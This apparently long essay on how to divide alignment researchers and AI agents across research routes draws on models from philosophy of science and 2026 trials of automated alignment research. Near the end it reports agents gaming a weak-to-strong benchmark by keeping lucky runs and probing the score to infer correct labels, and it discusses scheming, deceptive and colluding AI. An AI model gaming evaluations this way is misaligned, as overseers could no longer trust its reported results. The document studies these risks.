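|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 28.5% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 33.7% |
| 16, 11, 3 (the best split) | 35.8% |

When everyone is on A, moving one person to B loses 0.16 percentage points on A and gains 1.36 through B. Later moves help less. With 16, 11 and 3 people on the three routes, the last person on each adds slightly more than half a point and an extra person on any of them would add slightly less, so no further move would help.

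The equal split is only 2.1 points below the best one, and a planner can choose it without knowing anything about the routes. It is also safer if the ranking is wrong. Suppose the planner has swapped A and C, so that C is really the route with a 0.3 chance. Putting everyone on A then gives 9.5%, and the split of 16, 11 and 3 gives 26.5%, while the equal split still gives 33.7%. Expert rankings based on three or four ratings per area could easily contain such a mistake, which is a reason to divide people more evenly than one's best estimates suggest.

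### Routes that fail together

Now suppose that B can work only where A can, perhaps because both rely on people being able to judge a model's answers. A is still viable with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. Someone working on B can help only in cases where they could have helped just as much on A, and A can also work in cases where B can't. The best split becomes 22 people on A, none on B and 8 on C, with a 30.7% chance of success, even though B on its own is twice as promising as C.

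A planner who overlooked the dependence and kept the split of 16, 11 and 3 would have a 28.5% chance, the same as if everyone worked on A. Even if people on B made progress twice as fast as people on A, the best split would give B only three of the thirty. A planner who thinks the dependence is as likely as not should choose 17, 8 and 5, which gives an average chance of 32.4% over the two possibilities.

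Real routes probably share many assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques to see which would fail under the same conditions. They begin with defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If the ten always fail at the same time, the risk stays at 10%, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

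Three of Dung and Mai's seven techniques train a model on judgements of its outputs. The judge is a person in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another AI system in the version with AI feedback, and a supervisor less capable than the model in weak-to-strong generalisation. Debate and amplification (short for iterated distillation and amplification) are forms of scalable oversight. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal patterns that represent concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The table shows whether they think each condition threatens each technique.

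| Technique | High cost of safety | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | AI systems colluding | Narrow bad training that spreads | Work as hard to check as to do | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
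| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only in avoiding collusion, so funding all three would be close to funding a single route. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai want more work on whether the two can be combined. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the leading techniques do, which is why C gets eight people and B none in the example.

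Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for amplification, but their discussion allows that very capable AI helpers might deceive or collude. The table also doesn't give probabilities for the seven conditions, which a funder would need before using it to decide how many researchers to assign to each technique. Six of the seven techniques depend on models generalising safely from their alignment training, but this shared weakness won't matter much if safe generalisation turns out to be easy.

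### When every part is needed

If alignment needs all three routes to succeed, the planner has to multiply their chances. The best split is then 10, 10 and 10, with an overall chance of 0.15%. The split of 16, 11 and 3 gives about half that, and leaving any route without researchers gives zero. The best split depends on how many people each route needs to make progress. If C needed twice as many people as the others for the same progress, the best split would be 9, 9 and 12. The q values don't affect the best split, because each one scales the overall chance by a fixed factor however people are divided.

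Shared assumptions help in this case. Suppose B is viable whenever C is, and A whenever B is. All three are then viable 10% of the time, and ten people on each would give an overall chance of success of 2.5% instead of 0.15%. Planners should therefore prefer routes that rest on the same assumptions if they think alignment has several necessary parts, and routes that rest on different assumptions if they think any single success is enough.

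The dispute over eliciting latent knowledge is partly about which of these cases applies, since Wentworth thinks every solution needs it and some of his critics expect there to be solutions that don't.

### When a small team achieves nothing

The best split in the original example puts three people on C, which may be too few to produce anything if a route first needs people for several jobs, such as building the experimental software, running the models and choosing the questions. Suppose the formula applies to a route only when it has at least five people. The best split is then 15, 10 and 5, with a 35.6% chance of success. If the minimum is six, it is best to drop C and put 18 people on A and 12 on B, which gives a 35.5% chance.

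Dropping C lowers the chance by only 0.3 points compared with the original best split, so a planner who is unsure whether three people can do anything useful loses little by leaving the weakest route unstaffed. The loss is much greater if each route needs at least 16 people, because thirty people can't then staff two routes and the chance falls back to 28.5%.

### Why scientists spread out without a planner

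Most sciences, like alignment, have no central planner, and philosophers of science have asked whether researchers who choose their own approaches end up well distributed among them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by building models through guesswork. Each chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. These choices are individually reasonable but make a poor distribution for the community, which never finds the structure because only model-building would have worked.

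Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time. Kitcher also considers the reply that a scientist can believe one theory and work on another. He thinks this makes sense only for scientists who value the community's success as well as their own, because working on a theory they think is false is a poor way to reach true beliefs themselves.

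One of Kitcher's models uses the same return curve as the example above. With N people, two methods with potential p₁ and p₂, and a number k for how quickly both respond to extra staff, the best number for the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm. For thirty people on routes A and B, with k at 0.1, this gives 17 and 13. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. Treating them as independent gives 18 and 12. In his version A would have to be more than twenty times as promising as B before it deserved everyone.

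Kitcher then replaces the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning, so each chemist looks for the method with the highest chance of success per person working on it. Crowding therefore makes even the best method less attractive. Under this rule, the three routes get 20, 10 and 0 researchers, which gives a 35.3% chance of success. Prize-seekers would do nearly as well as the best planner, and much better than researchers who all joined the top-ranked route.

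Researchers can get stuck on one method, however. In Kitcher's other model, progress on a method is slow until it has a critical mass of people, then faster, then slow again near the limit. If everyone is on one method, nobody gains by switching alone, because one person achieves almost nothing on the other. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In alignment, a funder can start a route by paying for a team of six, whereas six researchers with separate grants might each wait for the others to start.

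Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, under which scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He explains the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible, and argues that it works especially well where any success after the first adds little. For example, a second team that finds the structure of the same molecule contributes almost nothing, so there is no reason to reward scientists for joining a programme that already has too many people.

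### Simulated explorers

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success, but Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who have to discover which approaches are good. Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square is one approach to a topic, defined as a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The square's height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Two hills stand on a flat plain, where the scientists start, and each scientist moves by one of three rules. "Controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer nearby squares that someone has already visited and found good. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited.

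Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but the successful runs took 6,075 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks prompt followers to explore. Because they expected maverick research to cost more, they recommended a community with many followers and a few mavericks.

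Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson inspected the code and found that the stimulation resulted from programming errors (*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2015). The followers' rule had "greater than or equal to" where the published description had "greater than", so on the flat plain most followers stepped back and forth between two squares forever. The controls were so slow because they stood still 98% of the time on the plain. Ten scientists who wandered the plain at random, and climbed when they reached a hill, found both peaks in an average of 249 rounds.

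After correcting the followers' rule, Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% when fifty mavericks joined them, so the whole improvement came from the mavericks' own exploring. Fifty mavericks explored 19% of the hills among a hundred followers but only 12% among four hundred, so the followers seemed to hinder them.

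Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, considers some of Weisberg and Muldoon's modelling choices implausible and offers an alternative in which a mixed community does have an advantage, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could change the results a good deal. Given this sensitivity, a funder shouldn't use these simulations to decide what proportion of mavericks to hire.

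Alexander and colleagues distinguish coordination, where people work on different projects, from cognitive diversity, where they choose their projects in different ways. Kitcher and Strevens argue only for coordination, and their case rests on diminishing returns, so the programming errors don't affect it. Thirty researchers with identical temperaments could still divide themselves 16, 11 and 3 among three routes.

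### Credit when success is hard to recognise

The incentives that spread scientists across methods depend on conditions that alignment mostly lacks. Kitcher assumes that anyone can recognise a method's answer as correct or incorrect. When he extends the model to rival theories, he also assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, which he calls a "very optimistic assumption". Weisberg and Muldoon's explorers always learn the true value of a square by visiting it. But an alignment method can pass every available test on today's models and fail on a more capable one. Colleagues can't award a prize for solving alignment if they can't tell who has solved it, so they give credit for things they can see, such as papers, benchmark results and methods that companies adopt. Researchers will then spread out according to their chances of producing those, and the resulting distribution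 may be very different from the one that a prize for solving alignment would produce.

The case for diversifying is also weaker if developers can't tell which route worked. In the example, there is a 35.8% chance that at least one route works. But suppose the failed routes also produce methods that look successful, and developers adopt the one from A. That method works 23.9% of the time with 16 people on A, but would work 28.5% of the time with all 30 on A. A planner who expects to choose blindly should therefore put everyone on the best route. Someone has to work on telling the methods apart before the field can get the full benefit of having several.

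Developers could avoid choosing by using several methods at once. Dung and Mai find that RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit together easily within the way models are built today. However, the first three share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture, so adding them would take considerable work. A method can also be useful in reserve, giving developers another training approach to switch to if, for example, models began to resist being shut down.

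A second success is therefore worth a lot in alignment, but the priority rule gives it almost no reward. Strevens similarly acknowledged in a later article, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), that two cures for one disease can do more good together than either alone if they help partly different patients. The article is mainly about herding, where one research programme attracts far more people than it should, even under the priority rule.

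Rewarding whoever is first has other drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of this rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking findings. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, races to publish first can also lower the quality of the work. Both problems would be serious in alignment research, which relies on finding out whether an apparent success is genuine.

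Ordinary scientific careers also reward caution. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through nearby possibilities, from "hot" ones, which jump to distant possibilities. He argues that competitive grants, peer review and large hierarchical laboratories all favour cold searches. A young scientist with little chance of a permanent job has little reason to risk working on a strange idea, and a laboratory head who pursues one also risks the careers of everyone in the group. Currie thinks this is often harmless, but that research on threats to human survival from new technology, including AI, needs hotter searches because these threats have no precedent to learn from.

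Currie's argument is informal and describes academic science in general, but much alignment research happens in companies and nonprofits, where the pressures differ. He also notes that a community can search widely even if each member is cautious, as long as its members start far apart. A funder who can't find bold researchers could therefore recruit careful ones from learning theory, neuroscience and security, and let each begin from what they know.

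AI tools may draw researchers back to the same routes, because they tend to suggest similar research directions to different people. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes a method to counter this. The method generates several candidate directions for each researcher and scores how well they suit that person. It then assigns directions one at a time, subtracting a penalty from any candidate that overlaps with those already assigned. The test set covers 95 AI researchers in five subfields. A funder could use the same procedure on grant proposals, but would need to change what counts as overlap. The study measures the community's diversity by how similar the directions are in meaning, but two proposals can describe quite different experiments and still depend on the same assumption about future models.

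### Covering different assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), written when the field was much smaller, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued for spreading researchers across different assumptions about advanced AI. Nobody knew what it would look like, so this made it more likely that at least some of them would be right. Her main example is how closely future systems will resemble present ones. People who expect a close resemblance have good reason to experiment on current systems, while people who don't expect one have more reason to work from first principles or look for safer designs.

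She also divided approaches by how abstract they are, whether researchers define a concept such as "harm" directly or have a system learn it from data, and whether they picture AI as one unified agent or as many separately trained parts. She used these divisions to look for gaps, and thought too few people were working on modular systems or on less popular learning algorithms. She also thought that research on side effects needed more abstract work, and that research on systems that game their rewards needed more experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical work on idealised agents, was controversial, but she considered it valuable because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

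Krakovna's examples are now dated. She wrote about agents that learn by trial and error, and her list doesn't include language models, the basis of most current systems. A funder who had filled every gap she named would still have missed language models. This supports her general warning about "unknown unknowns" more than her list.

Her argument also needs a minimum chance of success for a line of research, which she doesn't give. She counts a line as worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions, but people can disagree about which assumptions are reasonable, and a group may be the only one making an assumption because that assumption is wrong. The thirty-researcher example suggests that the minimum could be low. When B depends on A, an independent route should get its first researcher once its potential chance of success passes about 2.3%, less than a tenth of A's. A route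 with a 1% chance would get nobody, however unusual its assumptions were.

Krakovna suggested that funders could choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. A lottery would prevent them from always favouring the kinds of work they know, but it would not correct for too many applications of one kind. If forty of fifty acceptable proposals concern language-model evaluations, about four-fifths of the winners will too. To cover different assumptions, a funder would have to group the proposals by assumption and draw from each group.

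### One organisation and the whole field

The best split is for the field as a whole, and a single organisation usually shouldn't copy its proportions. Suppose 27 researchers elsewhere are already divided 16, 11 and 0 among routes A, B and C, and an organisation has three people to place. Putting all three on C raises the field's chance of success by 1.7 percentage points, while putting them on A, the best-ranked route, raises it by 1.4. The organisation should therefore specialise in C, the least promising route, because nobody else is working on it. If C needs at least six people, the organisation should instead join one of the larger efforts or find a partner.

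To act on this, the organisation has to know where everyone else is working. Published headcounts are too coarse and incomplete to show this, and they only show where people worked in the past. If ten organisations read the same count and all move to the empty route, they will crowd it. Announcing plans before hiring would help, and a large funder that sees many proposals at once can notice duplication before it happens. But relying on one funder is risky because a mistake in its view of the routes affects everyone it supports. Separate funders who disagree about which routes are best will spread researchers out even if they never consult each other.

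An organisation that takes on a long shot should also expect to fail. In the example, three people on C have a 2.6% chance of success, so nearly every such team would fail even if assigning them to C was the right decision. Kitcher recognised that somebody in a community may have to work on an approach they think inferior. People will rarely volunteer for this if funders judge each team only by whether its route worked. A better standard would be whether the team tested the route properly.

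The formula assumes that one success anywhere is enough for everyone, which may not hold for the large AI companies. A method that works on one company's models may not suit another's, and a rival may not share the details in time. A company that builds the most capable systems therefore has reason to pursue several routes itself, including some that others already cover. Dung and Mai also think such companies are well placed to find out whether debate can fit into existing training, since they already have the infrastructure.

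Dung and Mai expect companies to avoid Scientist AI and amplification, because using either would probably put them behind competitors. They suggest that publicly funded projects take these on. That would fill a gap in the field's research, but even successful work might not make the systems in use any safer unless companies could adopt the method without falling behind or governments were willing to require it.

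Some organisations now face the same allocation problem in their computing budgets because they use AI agents to do research. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a system that divides a fixed budget between planning and complete research attempts, and keeps untried alternatives so that it can return to them. The system matched or beat the AutoResearch system with fewer attempts on the same budget. It also did better when it adjusted how widely it explored based on the remaining budget than when it followed a fixed policy. However, the agents could measure how well each attempt had done, and alignment research often lacks such a measure.

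## How many researchers, human or AI, a route can absorb

The thirty-researcher example assumed that every route responds to extra staff in the same way, though real routes differ a good deal. Hundreds of people can look for misbehaviour in a model at the same time, but if they all worked on the same proof, most of them would be no help.

Three things limit how many researchers a route can use at once. The first is serial depth, the number of steps that researchers must finish in order. The second is coordination, the effort of dividing the work, avoiding duplication and fitting the results together. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of twenty contains 190. The third is supervision, the time available from people who can choose the questions and tell good results from bad ones. If each junior researcher needs four hours of guidance a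 week, a supervisor with 24 hours to spare can take on six.

### Work that people must do in order

Nate Soares of MIRI made serial depth the centre of a simple model. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 consecutive years each, and nobody can shorten those by adding staff. If everyone is equally able and moves to new work on finishing a piece, the whole job takes this long:

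| People | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |

With up to forty people, the finishing date depends on the total amount of work, so adding people brings it forward. Adding more than forty doesn't help, because each of the four longest pieces takes 25 years regardless of how many people there are. If advanced AI is 26 years away, forty people can finish with a year to spare, but if it is 24 years away, those four pieces will each be a year short however many people join.

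Soares was answering researchers who say that their work speeds up AI but helps alignment more, and so does good overall. By that reasoning, a project that completed all 900 parallel person-years at once and brought advanced AI forward by two years would be well worth doing. If advanced AI were 26 years away, however, the project would guarantee failure, because it would leave too little time for the work that has to be done serially.

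He also allowed for wasted effort, suggesting that a more realistic way to get the 900 person-years would be 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate of waste, the 620 technical FTEs in McAleese's count would need about 29 years for the parallel work, and adding people would shorten the project until the total reached roughly 720. A planner should therefore worry about serial depth if they think most current research is useful, but has more reason to hire, or to choose people better, if they think most of it is wasted.

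Soares thinks researchers can observe the behaviour of current systems mostly in parallel, but that building a theory of minds or optimisation is mostly serial work. He argues that general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed somebody to spend years reworking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field also needs a new generation, trained in a flawed framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years would be enough for a field of any size.

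Soares also thinks that people who can lead research rarely "stack", meaning that four times as many seldom finish in a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with a strong vision starts a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't speed each other up, and Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them. Good support might double one leader's pace. If every direction took 30 years, pursuing a hundred at once would still take 30 years.

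He concedes that adding directions helps a little because they differ in how long they take, but it could help more than that. Suppose every direction would eventually succeed, and their lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 50 years. On average, a single direction takes 30 years, the shortest of four takes 18, and the shortest of nine takes 14. Going from nine to thirty-nine saves only three more years. Under these assumptions, a funder should start several independent directions before enlarging any of them, but stop well short of dozens.

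### Objections to the serial model

One reader of Soares's argument noticed that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial of human activities. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. Another reader replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can say even in principle what solving it would involve. Once someone works that out, large numbers of engineers could help. If the reply is right, one conceptual advance can suddenly raise the number of people a route can absorb, perhaps from five theorists to five hundred engineers. A planner who had trained no engineers would then be short of them.

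A harder objection is that nobody knows in advance which work is serial. Prioritizing serial work makes sense only if planners can identify it, and they may need the results of parallel experiments to do so. Interpretability, for example, looks parallel because many people can study different parts of a network. But one reader pointed out that researchers first had to learn how to study this type of network at all, and each of those insights depended on the one before.

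Others questioned whether alignment needs the 25-year pieces. Some of Wentworth's critics expect that each generation of AI can help align the next. If so, a series of short projects would replace a few long theoretical ones. The projects would still have to be done one after another, but AI systems could do much of the work in each.

### The shortage of people who can lead

Supervision may stop a route from growing long before serial depth does. In a discussion memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023), who helps run MATS, argued that the field should pursue more efforts side by side, and that the number of good "research leads" mainly determines how many it can pursue. He describes a lead as someone with their own view of the threat and of how their research would reduce it. Such a view matters more in alignment than in most sciences because researchers get little feedback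 from reality and a new kind of AI can make an agenda obsolete. People without one can run useful experiments for a lead but may not notice when the experiments stop being relevant.

Kidd's evidence was a handful of cases. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, had shrunk, partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers. MIRI had barely hired for a long time, then took on five people as soon as one new lead joined. Few organisations had formed despite great interest in the field. Engineers were relatively easy to train, because programming bootcamps need machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, rather than scarce alignment researchers. He also thought that organisations should stay small, because their purpose is diluted when they grow faster than their research management.

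The record since then is mixed. McAleese's estimate of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a shortage of leads did not stop the field from growing. But his 68 active organisations average about nine people each, as one would expect if each lead can direct only a small group. In MATS's later interviews, many employers wanted people to run experiments, so leads were not the only shortage. Training programmes put the heaviest demand on leads. The 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 would fill about 670 full-time places. At four fellows per mentor, those places would require about 170 mentors, equal to more than a quarter of McAleese's technical headcount.

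This evidence doesn't distinguish Kidd's explanation from others, such as a shortage of money for small groups. A funder could test it by offering several established teams money for three more junior researchers each and asking what would prevent them from taking on that many. If most teams said their leads lacked the time, paying for more juniors would achieve little.

### More agents than a project can use

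A company with enough computing power can add a thousand AI agents to a project in an afternoon, so the limits on how many researchers a project can use become more important. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, disputes a standard assumption in growth models, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Two teams that independently write the same paper add only one paper to what people know. And no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

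In his model the useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(research inputs, inputs that current methods can use in parallel)

He calls the methods "parallelization technology". They include anything that helps people or agents divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Suppose a route has 100 agents and tools that let it use up to 200, so it gets the work of 100. A year later it has 1,600 agents and better tools that let it use up to 400. The number of agents has risen sixteenfold but the useful effort only fourfold, and adding another thousand agents with the same tools would not increase it.

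Trammell applies this to AI systems that improve AI research and so supply still more research effort. If the tools for parallel work improve at least as fast as the supply of effort grows, progress accelerates as explosively as the usual models predict. If the tools improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

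He expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people because each new copy can start with everything the others know. He therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But their similarity is also a weakness, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody yet knows which case applies, and Trammell proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient, and a fixed period to work on it. They would record the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The period is fixed because discoveries become harder as a project goes on, and in a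 longer run that effect would be hard to separate from crowding. An alignment funder could run the same test on each route that has a usable score, and stop paying for more agents once they add little to the score.

### What companies measured in 2026

AI companies are the first places where human researchers work alongside large numbers of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

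By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a researcher needs half an hour to check one agent's daily work, checking sixteen agents takes a full eight-hour day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their work on the company's latest models, although AI helped carry them out. The documented weeks that people worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI also rose 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers.

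Evidence conflicts on how much AI is speeding up AI research and development overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration at the company. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month, Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents there controlled part of the computing budget and used it to run their own experiments for the next model. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and observed no bottleneck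 that would stop it, though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

These findings concern different companies, and both could be right. Neither measures alignment research separately. If agents double the speed of AI development but not of alignment research, alignment researchers will have to deal with twice as much change each year in the systems they study.

### Which work people can check

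Whether agents can speed up alignment depends largely on whether people can judge the results. Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, a score shows whether a change helped. Reducing how often a model flatters its users, as measured by a standard test, is an example.
- In work that resembles normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but can test an interpretation by predicting the next result. Much interpretability research is like this.
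- In conceptual work, people can only think and argue. Examples include judging an overall safety strategy, or a threat that no current system can pose.

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating experimental and mathematical alignment research, because scientists have a good record of judging that kind of work. Philosophers and political thinkers have a much worse record of settling their disagreements, and he expects conceptual alignment research to have the same problem.

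Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to check. Many automated experimenters could test, for instance, whether debate between AI systems helps judges on questions with known answers, and how often good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. The aim is to build a trustworthy AI researcher, which is also Leike's first goal. Carlsmith thinks people can probably do this without major conceptual advances beyond the reach of experiment.

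The plan becomes harder if the agents are scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals). People could then rely only on results they can verify without trusting the agent, which excludes most conceptual work. Carlsmith also lists more ordinary ways the plan could fail: alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, companies may not bother to adapt their agents to it, and even a good automated researcher may arrive too late to finish the work.

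*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could be dangerous even if no agent is scheming. The research has to produce a judgement about whether the next AI system is safe, and nobody can check that judgement by releasing a dangerous system to see what happens. Researchers have to infer safety from substitutes such as honesty tests. Training agents on human approval then removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming.

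Errors that agents share are worse. Suppose a safety team starts at even odds that a model is safe, and a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test. Five independent passes raise the odds to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If one hidden flaw affects all five tests in the same way, they provide only as much evidence as one test, and the team should be 75% confident. Agents with the same training could produce hundreds of tests with the same flaw, which would raise the team's confidence without making the model any safer.

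Bowkis and colleagues also count steering research, including deciding whether a set of projects is broad enough, among the tasks that people judge badly. So agents may be least reliable at allocation itself.

### Mathematics without the long wait

Agents have gone furthest where people can check work exactly. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory, in October 2026, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing, in November, on the third day of a run.

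These results are evidence against one part of Soares's model, the assumption that deep theoretical work takes consecutive years. Agents have now done some of it in days, so a theory route with a clear list of conjectures could progress much faster than one would expect from its dozen or so human researchers.

But people had already stated both conjectures precisely and agreed that they mattered, whereas alignment theorists are still working out their definitions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe real AI systems. In Carlsmith's terms, the proving is easy to check and the choice of definitions is conceptual. If Soares is right that new concepts take the longest, faster proving shortens the theory route mainly by helping researchers discard unhelpful definitions sooner.

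### Two trials of automated alignment research

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

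The gap overstates how much better the agents were, because they had far more working hours than the two people and unlimited attempts at the test. Some agents also exploited the scoring. They retrained with many random starting points and kept the run that scored highest by luck, or changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

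The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried another high-scoring method on a commercial-scale model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without gaming them.

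A larger trial followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A method's score combined three to five tests and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

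On all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, and the agents cost about $4.

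The trial also bears on Kidd's argument. Agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and the 30 in which they chose their own direction. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each got a different direction, because without one they crowded into a few familiar ideas. But those directions were loose, and in early tests a list of specific ideas made the results much worse. Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas. The two findings would be consistent if a lead helps by spreading agents out rather than by telling them what to try.

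Either way, a person had already decided what problem mattered and what would count as progress, which Kidd thought was the hardest part of a lead's job. The trials show that agents need little human guidance once someone has given them a good score to improve, but not that agents can do without leads on a problem like eliciting latent knowledge, which has no such score.

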